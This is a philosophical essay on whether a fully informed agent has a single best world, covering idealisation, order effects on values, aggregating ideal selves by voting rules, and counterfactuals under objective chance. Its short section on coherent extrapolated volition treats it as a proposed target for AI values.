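Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases where information clearly helps. A thirsty person no longer wants to drink from a glass when he learns it contains poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes his mind when he learns the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard is less keen once he finds out that lifeguards earn less than philosophers.

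In each case, the new fact shows that getting what the person wants would conflict with something else he cares about, such as staying alive. But information can also change a person's motivation in ways that aren't improvements, which is a problem for full-information theories. Suppose full information gave Ada a vivid picture of every insect in her orchard, and it disgusted her so much that she never wanted to go near the place. The insects wouldn't harm her, and she would never ordinarily notice them. The orchard is no worse for her than before, even though she now wants it less.

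A defender of the theory could include only facts about what an option would be like for the person who chose it. This would exclude the facts about the insects, because Ada would never experience them. But it would exclude too much, because people also care about things they will never experience, such as whether a friend is loyal. The defender could instead include only facts that give Ada a good reason to change her mind, but then the theory would rely on an independent standard for good reasons.

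The best answer is probably to use Ada's own attitudes towards being influenced. If she would regard her disgust as a distortion, like a fear of flying that persists after someone has studied the safety statistics, the theory can discount it based on her own view. But she may have no settled view about many such influences, and in those cases the facts about her don't determine which ones count.

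Loeb's own objections, as Gwern summarises them, are more practical. Learning everything relevant could take many lifetimes, and a person's judgements might keep changing as new information arrived. The time needed is no problem for an imaginary advisor, and the changes are a problem only if they never stop. Ada's informed ranking would be the one she eventually settled on, so she would have no informed ranking if she switched between the orchard and the pond forever.

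Loeb thought that the laws of psychology might rule out a fully informed human being. Gwern replies that these laws describe only one of many kinds of mind that physics allows. This suggests that a mind could know everything relevant, but such a mind would be even less like Ada, and Rosati's question about its authority would be harder to answer.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" asks what justifies replacing a person's actual desires with informed ones, as full-information theories do. These theories are usually subjectivist, meaning they hold that something is good for a person because she wants it. Enoch argues that subjectivists have no good reason to care about desires she doesn't have.

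He compares idealising desires with checking a watch. It makes sense to change the batteries before using a watch to tell the time, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be nothing to improve. Similarly, it makes sense to correct someone's desires if they are a guide to what is good for her independently of what she wants, but subjectivists deny that there is any such good.

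Subjectivists could say that informed desires give more plausible answers. Enoch replies that many theories could give the same answers, and that adjusting a theory to fit them is ad hoc without some further reason. Lewis had suggested another defence, that people already treat informed desires as more authoritative. When unsure whether something is good, they try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks a better explanation of this practice is that people believe careful imagination helps them discover values that don't depend on it. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat a subjectivist who admits to revising the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that several prominent subjectivists present their theories as revisions of this kind.

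Sobel's 2009 paper gives a different reason why information matters. Someone who wants a thing only because she misunderstands it wants it as she falsely imagines it, not as it is. In one example, a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart but has never considered the marriage she would actually have. With accurate information, her desire would respond to the real marriage. This reason comes from the subjectivist idea that what she wants determines what is good for her, so it doesn't assume a right answer independent of her wants.

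He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They could do this without knowing or caring which flavour would win. The facts they want her to grasp accurately are about how each flavour tastes, not about which one she ought to prefer.

Enoch also claims that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because only those guarantee that a person's good won't seem alien to her. Sobel finds this hard to believe. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream needn't feel alienated from it just because she hasn't tried it. Visitors to a new town ask locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because it might give them unfamiliar desires.

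A theory can keep to actual desires and still account for some of these cases. Donald Hubin gives authority only to what a person already wants for its own sake, and treats information as a way to find out what would satisfy those desires. Ada might already want peaceful evenings and not know that a pond would provide them. Her basic values would then have favoured the pond all along, just as the man with the petrol wanted gin all along. But if living by water would give her a new love of frogs that didn't follow from anything she valued before, Hubin's theory and Sobel's could recommend different worlds.

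Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems partly successful, because a subjectivist has reason to ignore wants that rest on misunderstandings. But it supports only the changes that give a person a more accurate idea of her options. It doesn't justify making her cleverer or more self-controlled, except where she needs this to understand those options. Sobel also accepts that the justification weakens if nobody could forecast the options perfectly, and his own 1994 objections are a reason to doubt that anyone could. He still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being available.

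### Extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory of extrapolated volition is closely related to these accounts. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* introduces it with the example of someone who asks a friend for orange juice. The friend finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings that instead, because the person would want lemonade if she knew there was no orange juice.

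Besides more knowledge, Yudkowsky asks what a person would want if she had considered more arguments and understood herself better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give up the idea after a long discussion of what revenge does to societies. Someone who campaigns to ban green shoes might believe he is acting out of kindness, then discover that he is mostly bitter towards people who wear them. Yudkowsky also includes greater self-control, though according to Arbital this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

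Coherent extrapolated volition is his proposal for what a very advanced AI should do if its builders could reliably give it such a complicated goal. Roughly, the AI would act on what most existing people would want if their wishes were extrapolated in this way, to the extent that they would agree. If they agreed that nobody should be killed but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would prevent killings and leave the toppings alone.

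Sobel's 1994 objections also apply to extrapolated volition if working it out for one person involves comparing lives she hasn't led. The process might need some version of the amnesia procedure, and its result might be biased against ordinary lives. These problems are more serious if the process is supposed to define what is good for her than if it is only supposed to help find it. An AI that used it as a guide could misjudge a few lives slightly and still produce a very good outcome. But Arbital also presents extrapolated volition as a theory of what people mean by "right". Such a theory can't be defended as a useful guide, because there would be no independent answer for it to approximate.

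One way to avoid amnesia is to model several versions of a person who developed along different paths, and let them vote and bargain with each other. This adapts a parliament that Nick Bostrom suggested for people who are unsure which ethical theory is true. No member would need to remember every life, but this also means that none could compare them all. If most paths led to madness, a parliament drawn from them at random would be mostly mad, so the choice of members matters. Even sane members might argue for whatever would make the actual person more like themselves. As for the worry that an idealised self would want the actual one dead, an idealised self who knew how to improve an ordinary life might recommend that instead, though the actual person may not have that option.

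Extrapolation doesn't always produce a single answer, even in simple cases. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could give him the topping he would choose from all three at once, the one he would enjoy most, or the one he would want after learning that his preferences run in a circle. One could also let him choose for himself. These methods might lead to different pizzas, and the idea of extrapolation doesn't determine which method to use. But they all rule out a poisoned pizza, as well as green peppers if he likes those less than any of the three.

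A reader of *Against utilitarianism* argues that a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, just as a theory of sentience may reasonably leave open whether some insects are sentient. On this view, Sobel asks for too much when he expects a complete ranking. If well-informed versions of a person would disagree about which of two lives is better, the lives may be incomparable.

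This seems a fair defence of full-information theories, since a theory can be correct about a vague subject without making it precise. But such a theory doesn't give Ada a definite best world if it leaves the top lives unranked against each other.

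## Would all fully informed versions of an agent want the same world?

Suppose that the best world for Ada is the one she would want if she were fully informed, and that the doubts about whether she could have an ideal advisor can be answered. She could still become fully informed in more than one way, and the resulting versions of her might want different worlds.

### The order of the arguments

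Ada cares about the harvest from her field and its wildlife. Suppose she gives harvest a weight $h$ between 0 and 1, and wildlife a weight $1-h$. The orchard is worth $10h$ to her and the pond $10(1-h)$. The pasture offers some of each and is now worth 5 for any $h$. She starts with $h = 0.5$, so all three are worth 5.

She then hears two arguments she has never properly considered. The case for harvest moves $h$ halfway from its current value to 1, and the case for wildlife moves it halfway to 0.

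| Heard first | $h$ after one argument | $h$ after both | Orchard | Pasture | Pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.75 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Wildlife | 0.25 | 0.625 | 6.25 | 5 | 3.75 |

Both versions of Ada have heard the same arguments, but the pond is best for one and the orchard for the other. Hearing the arguments again doesn't settle which is best. If Ada keeps alternating between the arguments, $h$ approaches a cycle in which it is 1/3 after each case for wildlife and 2/3 after each case for harvest, so she keeps switching between the pond and the orchard.

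In some kinds of learning, the order doesn't matter. If Ada were collecting evidence about whether her soil is poisoned and reasoned carefully, she would reach the same probability whichever piece came first. Her weights could behave the same way. If the case for harvest doubled the ratio of $h$ to $1-h$ and the case for wildlife halved it, she would end at $h = 0.5$ in either order. But full information doesn't guarantee that a person's values will change in a way that is independent of order. In ordinary life, they often depend on who she happens to meet and which books she reads first.

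As with Enoch's watch, if Ada's informed wants determine what is good for her, there is no true value of $h$ for her to miss. We therefore need some other standard to say that she is biased towards whatever she heard last and that a properly idealised Ada would correct for this.

### Which way of becoming informed counts?

In "On the Limits of Idealized Values", Joe Carlsmith looks for such a standard and doesn't find one. He is criticising idealising subjectivism, a family of views that includes subjectivist full-information theories.

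Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose program has a slot containing the instruction to maximise paperclips. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and check the slot to make sure its values hadn't changed. They could find out what it values by reading the slot, without idealising it. People have no such slot, only a jumble of desires, habits and principles that idealisation is meant to turn into coherent values. So nobody can pick the right idealisation process by requiring it to preserve a person's real values, because on this view the process determines what those are.

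Suppose an altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods would turn her into an egoist, as it does its other readers. If her idealised self must have read everything, it has read the novel and is glad it did. But the novel looks like brainwashing to her present self. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide whether reading it should count as part of idealisation.

One option is to rely on the facts alone. Full information is the best candidate, since someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. It would correct Ada's mistakes about how to get what she wants, but idealisation also has to resolve conflicts between the things she wants for their own sake. Carlsmith argues, in the spirit of Hume, that if partial knowledge can't determine what people should want for its own sake, complete knowledge can't either. Adding further requirements, such as calmness or a vivid imagination,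 raises the question of why those traits count and not others. Standards borrowed from science, such as a preference for simple theories, can't be justified in the usual way. Scientists have reason to use them because they tend to lead to the truth, but here there is no independent truth for them to lead to.

The second way is to use the agent's actual attitudes towards methods of reflection. But Ada may be as torn about methods as she is about her field, and Carlsmith compares relying on her attitudes in that case to telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. He also asks why her attitudes towards methods should overrule all her others. If a method she approves of would make her give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably turn against the method. If her current approval settled the matter, she could never be wrong about which method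 to use. Yet people do seem to make such mistakes, for example by favouring a method that fixes their beliefs early and keeps them ignorant forever.

The third way is to use the method she would choose if she were idealised, but this is circular until someone specifies how to idealise her. One could require only that she would approve of the method after going through it, but this is far too easy to satisfy. The Ada who heard about harvest first now cares more about wildlife, and is glad that the case for wildlife came last, when it could have its full effect. The other Ada is equally glad about her own order. Even brainwashing can meet this requirement if it makes the victim grateful for it.

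Adding more checks doesn't help, because there is no natural place to stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies approving every step, and then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

This argument seems right, but it shows only that if the informed versions of a person disagreed, there would be no neutral way to choose one of them as the authority. It doesn't show that they would disagree, and how much it matters depends on how much they would.

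### Greenie and her ideal selves

The philosopher Joshua Gert has suggested that subjectivism, which is based on desires, should leave fewer choices open than a theory based on objective values, because desires can plausibly be measured on a single scale of strength and objective values often can't. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, replies that idealisation adds options as well as removing them. It removes fame for someone who would hate the training and the scrutiny, but adds everything she would want if she knew about it, like the pineapple in Sobel's example.

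Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and wants very strongly to protect the environment. She could do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investment banker who funds green technology. She could also become a violent eco-terrorist and find the planning stimulating, her comrades loyal and the cause deeply meaningful. An objectivist can exclude this life because there are reasons not to kill people, whatever Greenie wants, but a subjectivist can't exclude it on that ground if the desires behind it are coherent and well informed.

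Perhaps a single ideal Greenie can understand all these lives and finds them equally attractive, so she can't tell the actual Greenie which to choose. Or perhaps no single self can understand them all, and Greenie has several ideal selves who disagree. The terrorist despises the conservationist's comfortable life, and the terrorist's violence horrifies the conservationist. Horne thinks the result is indeterminate either way.

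The first possibility is harmless if the lives are exactly tied. But the small-improvement argument suggests they aren't, since a slightly higher salary at the bank probably wouldn't make banking better than marine biology. The second possibility is a problem either way.

Horne considers whether a subjectivist could break the deadlock by favouring the self whose values are simplest or most elegant. But a subjectivist can't appeal to elegance if it matters independently of what Greenie wants. And if elegance is part of what makes a self ideal, all her ideal selves already have it, so it can't decide between them.

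A more natural tie-breaker is to choose the ideal self closest to the actual one, but someone would have to decide whether to measure closeness by the number of values preserved, their strength, or how long the agent has held them. Horne also sees no reason to favour the starting point, given that people idealise because the actual self is confused and poorly informed. This seems a little too quick. A subjectivist cares about Greenie's desires because they are hers, so it isn't strange to prefer changes that preserve more of them. But closeness doesn't always break the tie. Ada started at 0.5, and her two informed versions end at 0.375 and 0.625, which are equally far away.

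### Would the versions converge?

These problems would disappear if every reasonable way of becoming informed led to the same values. Carlsmith accepts that this might happen, and that the order in which someone learns things might make little difference in the end.

Michael Smith has argued that fully rational agents must converge on the same desires. On his view, a fully rational agent must be able to justify her desires systematically, and other people must be able to recognise the justification. Adler (2016) reconstructs the argument in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*. If two agents have the same information and reason equally well but want different things, and both know this, neither can regard her own desires as justifiable to the other.

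Adler points out that this works only if a justification can't refer to the person giving it. Someone might prefer Renaissance painting because it fits the aesthetic values she grew up with, while someone else prefers modern painting for the same kind of reason. Each can fully understand the other without changing her mind. Smith could insist that rationality excludes such reasons. Adler thinks that view is reasonable, but that rejecting it is equally reasonable, since economists and many philosophers think rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent.

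Smith and Adler compare different people. Versions of one person share their genes, childhood and initial values, so there is more reason to expect them to agree, but the two Adas share all of this and still disagree. Both care about harvests and wildlife, and each can justify her choice by a value the other also holds, though they give these values different weights.

Experiments can't produce fully informed people, but they can show how particular kinds of information affect moral judgements. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 2,159 participants, who each judged two moral dilemmas and reported how confident they were. Some then saw a short summary of how controversial the dilemma was, how certain other people were, or both, while a control group did a different task. Afterwards, everyone judged the dilemmas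 again.

In the control group, 5.3% of judgements weakened, meaning that the participant changed their verdict or became less confident in it. The figure was 10.6% for those who saw how certain others were, 15.9% for those who saw the controversy, and 12.1% for those who saw both. But all three kinds of summary also made more judgements strengthen than in the control group. (The researchers could measure this for only 1,924 of the 4,318 judgements, because the rest started at the highest level of confidence.)

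Learning about other people's views therefore didn't simply make participants more doubtful. These results give some reason not to assume that more information pushes everyone in the same direction. But they are weak evidence about convergence, because they show how each person's judgement changed, not whether participants' views ended up closer together. Reading a short summary is also very different from reflecting on everything relevant.

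### When disagreement is harmless

Perhaps the versions don't have to agree about everything for some answers to be clear, just as some men are definitely bald even though others are borderline cases. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or filling the universe with helium. He could be confident that these would be mistakes for him without knowing exactly what his idealised selves would want instead.

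This reply works whenever the disagreement doesn't affect which option is best. If every informed version of Ada ended up with $h$ between 0.55 and 0.65, they would disagree about how much better the orchard is, but all of them would choose it. Her actual range includes values on both sides of 0.5, so her informed versions disagree about which option is best. This is like having to decide whether to award a prize for being bald when the only candidate is a borderline case.

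Adler's Unanimity Rule makes this reply more precise by keeping only the comparisons on which all the fully informed versions agree. One option is at least as good as another if every version finds it at least as good. It is better if, in addition, at least one version strictly prefers it. If two versions have opposite preferences, the options are incomparable.

To see what this leaves, suppose Ada could also plant a sparse orchard, worth $8h$, or build a car park, worth nothing to her.

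| Use of the field | Harvest heard first | Wildlife heard first |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Pasture | 5 | 5 |
| Pond | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| Sparse orchard | 3 | 5 |
| Car park | 0 | 0 |

Both versions rank the car park last and prefer the full orchard to the sparse one. The pasture is also better than the sparse orchard, because one version prefers it and the other is indifferent. These are six of the ten possible comparisons. The two versions disagree on the other four: full orchard against pasture, full orchard against pond, pasture against pond, and pond against sparse orchard.

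The result is a partial ranking with three maximal options and no optimal one, so it doesn't pick out a best world. It is still useful to Ada, because it rules out building the car park or spacing her trees too widely.

The agreement is also fragile. Adding another version of Ada can destroy an agreement but never create one, and there may be a great many versions, since ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. If a single order led her to love car parks, the car park would no longer count as worse than anything that version ranked below it. Ada could exclude that version as a freak, but she would need a standard for which versions to exclude, and Carlsmith argues that no neutral one is available.

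### Voting among ideal selves

A majority vote would stop one eccentric version from blocking all the others. But with only Ada's two versions, every vote between the orchard, the pasture and the pond is a draw. Suppose a third version has also heard an argument that left her with $h = 0.55$. She prefers the orchard, so it wins by two votes to one. If she had ended with $h = 0.45$, the pond would have won. So the result depends on which versions get a vote, and it isn't obvious how to count the possible versions of an agent.

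Majorities can also run in a circle. Suppose three versions of Ada rank her options as follows:

- orchard, pasture, pond
- pasture, pond, orchard
- pond, orchard, pasture

Two of the three versions prefer the orchard to the pasture, two prefer the pasture to the pond, and two prefer the pond to the orchard. The same circle in Ada's own preferences left her without a best option, but here it arises even though each version has a consistent ranking.

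Adler proves that the problem goes well beyond majority voting. His result concerns ideal advisors who are different actual people with impartial moral preferences, but the mathematics is the same for a finite number of versions of one person. He places four conditions on any rule that combines the advisors' rankings into one:

- If every advisor prefers one option to another, it is better.
- If every advisor finds one option at least as good as another, it is at least as good.
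- Every advisor counts equally.
- How two options compare depends only on how the advisors rank those two.

The combined ranking must also be transitive, though it may have gaps. If there are more than two options, and the advisors could have any combination of transitive rankings, the Unanimity Rule is the only rule that meets all the conditions. This result is closely related to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which states that no acceptable rule can produce a combined ranking without gaps.

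Someone who wants a more decisive rule has to give something up, such as the assumption that the advisors could disagree in every possible way. Majority voting produces a complete and transitive ranking if the number of voters is odd, each has a complete ranking, and their preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Ada's versions have single-peaked preferences when they differ only in $h$ and choose among the orchard, the pasture and the pond, as long as none of them has $h$ at exactly 0.5.

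But Adler thinks the same pattern of preferences should always give the same result, whatever the options are. Suppose that for every number of options, there is some choice on which advisors could disagree in any way. Then Adler's requirement rules out majority voting even where it would have worked. This requirement is easier to question than the others, because it seems reasonable to use majority voting about fields, where it works, without also using it for choices where it would fail.

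We could also drop the fourth condition and use a points system. In the Borda count, which Horne discusses, each voter gives no points to her last choice, one to the next, and so on up. Suppose three versions of Ada prefer the orchard to the pond and two prefer the pond to the orchard. The orchard wins by three points to two. If we then add a marsh, which every version thinks is worse than the pond, the first three versions rank it last and the other two rank it second, above the orchard. The orchard gets six points, the pond seven and the marsh two, so the pond wins.

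A defender of the Borda count could say that the rankings of the marsh show how strongly the versions feel, since two of them prefer even a marsh to an orchard. But it is odd for the best use of the field to depend on whether the list includes an option nobody thinks is best.

Horne is fairly confident that some voting procedure could solve the technical problems. He expects it to favour moderate options, so the result for Greenie would not be a career in terrorism. Adler's theorem makes this less encouraging, because different procedures violate different conditions and can produce different winners. Choosing between them therefore requires another value judgement.

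Horne's own objection to voting is that people would lose touch with their reasons. Almost nobody could work out the result of an election among all their ideal selves. Even someone who knew the result might not care, because the selves who voted for the winning option could have had contradictory reasons. Subjectivism would then lose one of its main attractions, that a person's reasons are supposed to connect with what motivates her.

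### Letting the actual self choose

Horne proposes instead that the actual person decide which ideal self to trust. That self is the one she would choose to be if she were aware of all of them, and she should do what it would want. He calls this the trusteeship solution because the chosen self, like a trustee, looks after the actual person's interests without taking orders from her.

Horne gives the final decision to the actual agent, whose confusion and ignorance were the reason for idealising. This may seem perverse, but he replies that she is choosing from a list already narrowed by information and rationality. She can't choose to drink petrol believing it is gin, because no ideal self would recommend it. He also denies that she would always choose the most familiar self. Greenie might look at the eco-terrorist and suddenly realise that this is what she has been looking for. This example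 answers the worry about familiarity, but many readers will find it a reason to doubt the proposal.

Horne argues that even if Greenie is free to choose between her ideal selves, she can go wrong by following one today and another tomorrow, because choosing changes her situation. Once she has committed herself to marine biology, her ideal selves are idealisations of someone with that commitment and the investments that go with it. She can still switch to banking, but only if an ideal self would support the switch after considering her commitment and what she would lose by switching.

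Horne thinks people already reason in roughly this way when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because of who they would have to become to succeed in it. This makes the proposal more practical than a vote among imagined versions of the agent.

This proposal gives a definite answer only if there is a fact about which ideal self the actual person would choose, and Horne accepts that the problem would remain if there weren't. He also admits that nobody could survey all their ideal selves. The choice is therefore hypothetical, and someone has to describe the situation in which it is made. Ada starts with $h = 0.5$ and has no preference between the orchard and the pond. If she met her two ideal selves one after the other, she might side with whichever spoke last, and the best use of her field would again depend on the order.

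Carlsmith also leaves the choice to the actual person, but he means a real choice, not a hypothetical one. He thinks people partly create their values by deciding what to stand for, and that they could reject an idealised self even if every method of reflection led to it. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend wouldn't have to accept that self's values. On this view, Ada's informed selves are only advisors, and until she decides how far to trust them, there may be no fact about whether the orchard or the pond is best for her.

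## What if the world or the agent is not deterministic?

In the cases so far, each use of Ada's field led to one definite result, even when she couldn't tell which. Now suppose that the result depends on chance. Ada knows that her soil is sound, but the only saplings she can buy carry a dormant virus. After planting, the virus has an objective chance of one half of becoming active, and whether it does is as random as the decay of a radioactive atom. The orchard is worth 10 to her if the virus stays dormant and 0 if it becomes active. The pasture is worth 7.

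This resembles the case of the poisoned soil, except that the soil was already in one condition or the other, so Ada could have tested it to find out which world was best. Here no test would help, because nothing about the saplings beforehand determines what will happen to them.

If Ada plants the orchard, she will eventually find out whether it is better than the pasture. But if she keeps the pasture, the chance event never takes place. Whether she has chosen the best world then depends on what would have happened to trees that nobody planted. (If the danger were a late frost that came or stayed away whatever she did, most people would say that the actual weather settles the question.)

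### The trees that nobody planted

On Lewis's account, "If Ada had planted the trees, they would have lived" is true only if they live in all the worlds most similar to ours in which she plants them. They live in some of these worlds and die in others. So it is false that they would have lived and false that they would have died.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that there is always exactly one most similar world, so one of the two statements is true, but he didn't think the facts always determine which. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, explains that Stalnaker considers every acceptable way of picking the most similar world. When these ways disagree, as they do about Ada's trees, what would have happened is indeterminate.

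Stalnaker's view fits the way people talk. *Illusions of Commutativity*, by Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, discusses the sentences "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" and "Every student would have failed if they had goofed off", which sound equivalent. On Lewis's view, only the first is true if the results would have depended on chance, because it is then false of each student that they would have passed and also false that they would have failed.

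Probabilities also seem to favour Stalnaker. Intuitively, the probability that the trees would have lived if Ada had planted them is the probability that they live given that she plants them, which is one half. The probability that they would have died is also one half. Santorio, in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics*, shows that because the two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is 1. But someone who accepts Lewis's view and knows the chances should be certain that both are false. Lewis's defenders could reply that people who call it 50% likely that the trees would have lived really mean that the trees would have had a 50% chance of living.

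Todd and colleagues don't trust the evidence from ordinary speech, because many other words behave the same way. For example, "No student thinks they passed" sounds equivalent to "Every student thinks they failed". If such sentences really were equivalent, everyone would have an opinion about everything, and even a two-year-old would have a view on whether Homer existed.

They also ask us to imagine 100 identical fair coins that nobody ever flips. If Stalnaker's principle holds, there is an exact sequence of heads and tails in which the coins would have landed. Yet nothing about the coins, or about anything else, could explain why the first would have landed tails and the second heads. Stalnaker can answer that the sequence is indeterminate. Todd and colleagues think this answer has a drawback. If one of the two statements "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" is true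 of a coin, and only an unexplained fact could make either of them true, then by ordinary logic there are unexplained facts of this kind. Someone who accepts the principle but not the unexplained facts has to reject this argument, even though it looks harmless.

Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis. He argues that denying that the trees would have lived is different from asserting that they would have died, and uses this distinction to defend the principle that every statement is either true or false.

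Neither view gives Ada a definite best world, though Lewis's seems more natural here. On Lewis's view, it is false that planting would have led to a better world and also false that it would have led to a worse one. On Stalnaker's view, one of these claims is true, but it is indeterminate which.

### Hidden facts and regret

Some philosophers accept, without an explanation, that for every choice Ada didn't make, there is one complete history that would have followed, even if chance was involved. Hájek traces the idea to the followers of the theologian Luis de Molina and lists several recent defenders. If this view is right, Ada has a best world, although nobody like her could find out which it is.

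The view is appealing because predictions seem to work this way. Someone who says that a coin will land heads is right if it does, even though the result is a matter of chance. Hájek objects that an ordinary event, the coin's landing, eventually tests the prediction, while nothing ever tests a claim about a coin that nobody tosses. The view also needs an enormous number of these facts, at least one for every possibility that never came about.

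*No fact of the middle* (Khoo 2021) argues from regret that there are no "middle facts", which are facts about how an undetermined outcome would have turned out. Suppose Ada keeps the pasture, and it is a middle fact that the trees would have lived. She has then missed a better world, and perhaps she should regret it. But nobody could know the middle fact, so nobody could know whether she should. Khoo thinks people clearly do know whether regret is fitting in some cases like this.

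His view has an awkward consequence. If there are no middle facts, it isn't true that an unflipped coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. Yet for all we know, either might be true. Khoo argues that opponents of middle facts can resolve this tension, and that doing so strengthens their case.

The lack of a fact also affects what a person ought to have done. Kolodny and MacFarlane suggested that we can understand the objective "ought" by asking what an omniscient being would advise. Hare (2011) argues in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* that a fully informed and benevolent observer would sometimes want you to do something other than what there is most reason to do.

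Ada's saplings suggest how this could happen. Suppose she will plant them and they will live. An observer who could see the future would want her to go ahead, because 10 is better than 7. But when Ada chooses, the trees are as likely to die as to live, so she arguably has more reason to keep the pasture. If Ada will keep the pasture, even a complete view of the future doesn't help the observer, because there are no trees in it. The observer could still prefer one option because of the chances, but couldn't tell Ada afterwards that the orchard would have been better.

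### Tiny chances and imprecise options

The problem arises for people as well as for virus-ridden saplings. Pitcovski and Peet (2022), in *Counterfactuals, indeterminacy, and value*, examine the common view that an event harms someone if she would have been better off without it. In one of their cases, Ruth intends to toss a coin to decide which way to turn at the next junction in a wood. Turning right would very probably lead her to treasure, and turning left to kidnappers. She dies suddenly before she gets there. If her remaining life would have been worth 5 with the treasure and −5 with the kidnappers, it is indeterminate whether her death was bad for her, which Pitcovski and Peet find reasonable.

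They are more worried about very small chances. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, almost anything has some chance of happening. Suppose someone dies at twenty. In most of the nearest worlds where she survives, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6. But in a few, a freak quantum event damages her brain and leaves her in constant pain, and the rest of her life is worth −10. If all these worlds count as equally close to ours, it is indeterminate whether her death was worse for her by up to 6 or better for her by 10. By the same reasoning, even the claim "the pasture is worth 7" would fail, because the pasture has a minute chance of being a disaster.

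One repair is to ignore unusual outcomes and count a counterfactual as true if it holds in most of the nearest worlds. Pitcovski and Peet show that this goes wrong when the actual outcome is unusual. Suppose the saplings had only a one in ten chance of living, but Ada planted them and they lived. She has 10 instead of the 7 she would have had from the pasture, so planting benefited her. If she had kept the pasture, the trees would have died in most of the nearest worlds in which she planted them, so not planting would have benefited her too, by 7, and whichever option she takes counts as better than the other.

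Some of the difficulty would remain even if the world were deterministic. Hájek borrows Hare's example of a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors, where the result depends on exactly how hard someone spins it. If nobody spins it, there is no fact about whether it would have stopped on red, because "if you had spun the wheel" doesn't specify how hard.

Hájek applies this to someone who helps an old lady across the street when he could have gone to the pub. He might have arrived at any of many slightly different moments. A millisecond's difference could affect who meets whom, which children are conceived, and eventually whether the world gets more saints or more tyrants. So there may be no fact about whether going to the pub would have led to a better world.

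One could describe the option more precisely, down to the millisecond of arrival, but people can't choose their arrival time that exactly. Hájek calls this the problem of clumsiness. Even the more precise description would not determine the rest of history. Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, has suggested that under determinism a precisely described act fixes which world would result. Hájek replies that a person is a tiny part of the world, and that what follows also depends on the state of everything else.

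In a deterministic world, each of Ada's choices leads to exactly one history only if "planting the orchard" means one exact way of planting it, with everything else specified too. If she cares only about the field, these details don't matter, because every way of planting healthy saplings on sound soil is worth 10. But if she cares about all of future history, some ways of planting may lead to better worlds than the pasture and others to worse ones, and then there is no fact about which use of the field is best.

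### Ranking options by their chances

The usual solution is to compare options by expected utility, using objective chances as the probabilities. The orchard scores 5 and the pasture 7, as they did when the soil might have been poisoned, so Ada should keep the pasture.

Hájek recommends using chance-weighted value in objective consequentialism, the moral theory on which the right act is the one with the best consequences. He imagines a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device that goes off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he connected it, since the coin might land tails. So if we judge the act only by what *would* happen, we miss most of what is wrong with it. Chance-weighted value counts the deaths at half their full weight.

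Using chances also avoids the problem of options that look better only when someone takes them. If saplings have a one in ten chance of living, the value of planting them is 1, whether or not Ada plants them and whatever then happens. Chances are also less sensitive to detail. The result of a coin toss may depend on how someone tosses it, but the chance of heads is one half. Hájek accepts that this approach needs objective chances for a very wide range of events, conditional on acts that nobody performs. He thinks science already commits us to chances, and that they are less mysterious than facts about how unflipped coins would have landed.

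This gives Ada an optimum again, but among prospects rather than worlds. Suppose the pasture were worth only 4. The orchard, at 5, would then be the best option, but it could lead to a world worth 10 or a world worth 0. Before the virus becomes active or fails to, "the best world Ada can bring about" doesn't refer to either, because the most she can do is give the world with healthy trees a chance of one half.

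Because chances change over time, the best prospect does too. Suppose the pasture is again worth 7, and that before committing the field, Ada could plant all the saplings in pots to see whether the virus became active. She would plant the orchard if the trees were healthy and keep the pasture if they weren't. This prospect is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 7 = 8.5$, so using the pots is worth up to 1.5 more than keeping the pasture without testing. Unlike a soil test, which reveals an existing fact, the pots make the chance event happen early enough for her to respond to it.

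Some of the chances may concern Ada's own later choices. Suppose the trees will thrive only if she prunes them every winter. Moral philosophers disagree about whether what a person would freely do later affects what she ought to do now. *Probabilism* points out that both sides usually assume there are truths about what she would freely do, which conflicts with the idea that freedom requires an open future. It defends a position that doesn't rely on such truths. Ada can treat her pruning the same way as the virus. If healthy trees are worth 10, dead ones are worth 0, and the chance that she will keep pruning is 0.6, the orchard is worth 6 and she should keep the pasture.

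### When the agent is random

Chance can also affect what Ada wants. Suppose that if she became fully informed, chance events in her brain would make her prefer the orchard with probability 0.6 and the pond with probability 0.4. Two versions of her could hear the same arguments in the same order and still disagree.

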